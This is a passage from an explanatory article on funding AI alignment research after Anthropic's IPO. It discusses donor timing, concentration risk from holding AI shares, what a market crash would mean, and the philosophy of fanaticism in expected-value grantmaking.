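Alignment research may receive only a small part of this money. Olson reports that Anthropic has named AI's effects on jobs as a possible use of the company fund and says its own safety research will continue inside the company. Nobody yet knows what the founders and employees will choose to fund. According to Transformer, those donors are likely to favour the kind of safety work that makes Anthropic look responsible, and unlikely to support groups that want to halt AI development. To protect its independence, the testing group METR refuses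 money from AI companies and their executives. Donors who share an employer may therefore make the same mistakes about research, as well as lose money at the same time.

The money will also take time to arrive. Most employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November 2027 for some of theirs. Donors can then leave gifts for years in donor-advised funds, charitable accounts with no annual payout requirement. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), Kumar Garg, who matches funders with scientific projects, says that spending philanthropic money well is hard and "not an automatic step".

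### Whether the money comes when it is needed

Chen asked several people how likely it was that leading AI companies would lose about 80% of their value within two years. One reported getting an estimate of 10% from the AI model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Another suggested that a crash might not matter much to AI safety, because money would be worth far less in a world where AI had disappointed investors.

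Suppose a crash cuts all funding for alignment research to a fifth of its current level. If progress grows with the square root of funding, the next dollar would then buy 2.2 times as much progress as it does today. It would be worth less than a dollar today only if the crash also reduced the danger so much that progress on alignment became less than 45% as valuable as before. If instead 1,000 times the money does 500 times as much good, the next dollar would buy only 1.2 times as much progress, and the threshold would be 85%.

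The cause of the crash matters. If AI progress stalled, researchers would probably have more time before the danger arrived. But Anthropic's shares could also collapse because a less careful rival had overtaken the company or, as Chen suggests, because a government had shut it down in favour of a competitor. Donors would then lose their money while the danger stayed the same or grew.

If AI progress is unexpectedly fast, AI shares would probably rise, so donors who hold them would be richest when the danger was closest. Buying an asset that gains value when one's cause most needs money is sensible insurance, and it could justify holding some AI shares. But most of these donors hold so much because they worked for the companies or invested early, rather than as insurance, and the gains may come too late to pay for research that takes years.

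A donor who holds AI shares can reduce the problem by selling some when the rules allow, or by giving sooner. Jeff Kaufman, who leads a project on detecting new diseases, made a similar argument for smaller donors on an effective altruism forum. Transformer reports him arguing that if much more money is coming next year, an ordinary donor's dollar does more good now. Grantees can also protect themselves by having several funders. The head of a charity for wild animals told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too much on any one. But an alignment group with five donors who all hold AI shares still depends on the value of those shares.

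### Tiny chances of enormous value

Suppose one grant is certain to save a million lives, and another has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10¹⁹ lives, perhaps by securing a very long future for humanity. The second has an expected value of ten million lives, so a risk-neutral funder should choose it, even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing. Philosophers call this fanaticism, meaning that for any sure good and any chance above zero, some prize is large enough to make her prefer the chance.

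Some philosophers defend preferring a tiny chance of an enormous payoff to a certain good. Most people would give up a certain good for a 99% chance of one ten times as large. It seems just as reasonable to trade that gamble for one that is 99% as likely to pay off and has a prize ten times larger. After 2,000 such steps, the chance of winning is about one in 500 million and the prize is unimaginably large. Anyone who prefers each gamble to the one before, and has consistent preferences, must prefer the last gamble to the certain good. To avoid that conclusion, they have to name a step at which a prize ten times as large isn't worth a 1% cut in the chance of winning, and no step looks like the right place to stop.

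The simplest way to reject fanaticism is to ignore chances below some threshold, such as one in a million. But if 10,000 donors each have a separate one-in-ten-million chance of preventing a disaster, each of them would ignore it, although together they have a 0.1% chance. Caution about bad outcomes doesn't solve the problem either. A funder who uses the p² rule would refuse the one-in-a-trillion gamble, but would accept it if the prize were more than 10³⁰ lives. A limit on how valuable any outcome can be does rule out fanaticism, but it implies that saving another billion people hardly matters in a world already near the limit.

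An alignment funder can often avoid settling the question, because the case for her grants may not depend on the future being vast. Suppose an extra $1 billion for alignment research would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people alive by a tenth of a percentage point, and that smaller sums have proportionate effects. A $1 million grant then lowers the chance by one in a million, which saves 8,000 lives on average, or one for every $125. Karnofsky's safe grant saves one for every $2,000. The chance that this one grant prevents the catastrophe is tiny, but the field's combined chance is not, much as a single vote can matter in an election that millions of people decide.

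If the research is a hundred times less effective, the grant saves 80 lives on average, at $12,500 each, and Karnofsky's safe grant is better. On these numbers, the two grants are equally good when each $1 million of research reduces the chance of catastrophe by one in 16 million. A funder can justify her grant by the people alive today if she believes it does better than that. If she believes it does worse, she has to count future generations, and the smaller the reduction, the more she relies on there being enormous numbers of future people. On Pettigrew's figures for the long happy future, a risk-neutral donor would choose a one-in-14-billion reduction in the chance of extinction over saving a hundred children.

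Nobody can measure a one-in-16-million reduction in risk, so the funder's estimate has to come from a chain of guesses. The possibility of harm matters most here, because a slight chance of making things worse can cancel most of a slight chance of making them better. Both chances may look too small to worry about, but if a $1 million project has a one-in-ten-million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a one-in-twenty-million chance of causing one by speeding up AI, its net benefit is one in twenty million, which is below the one-in-16-million threshold.
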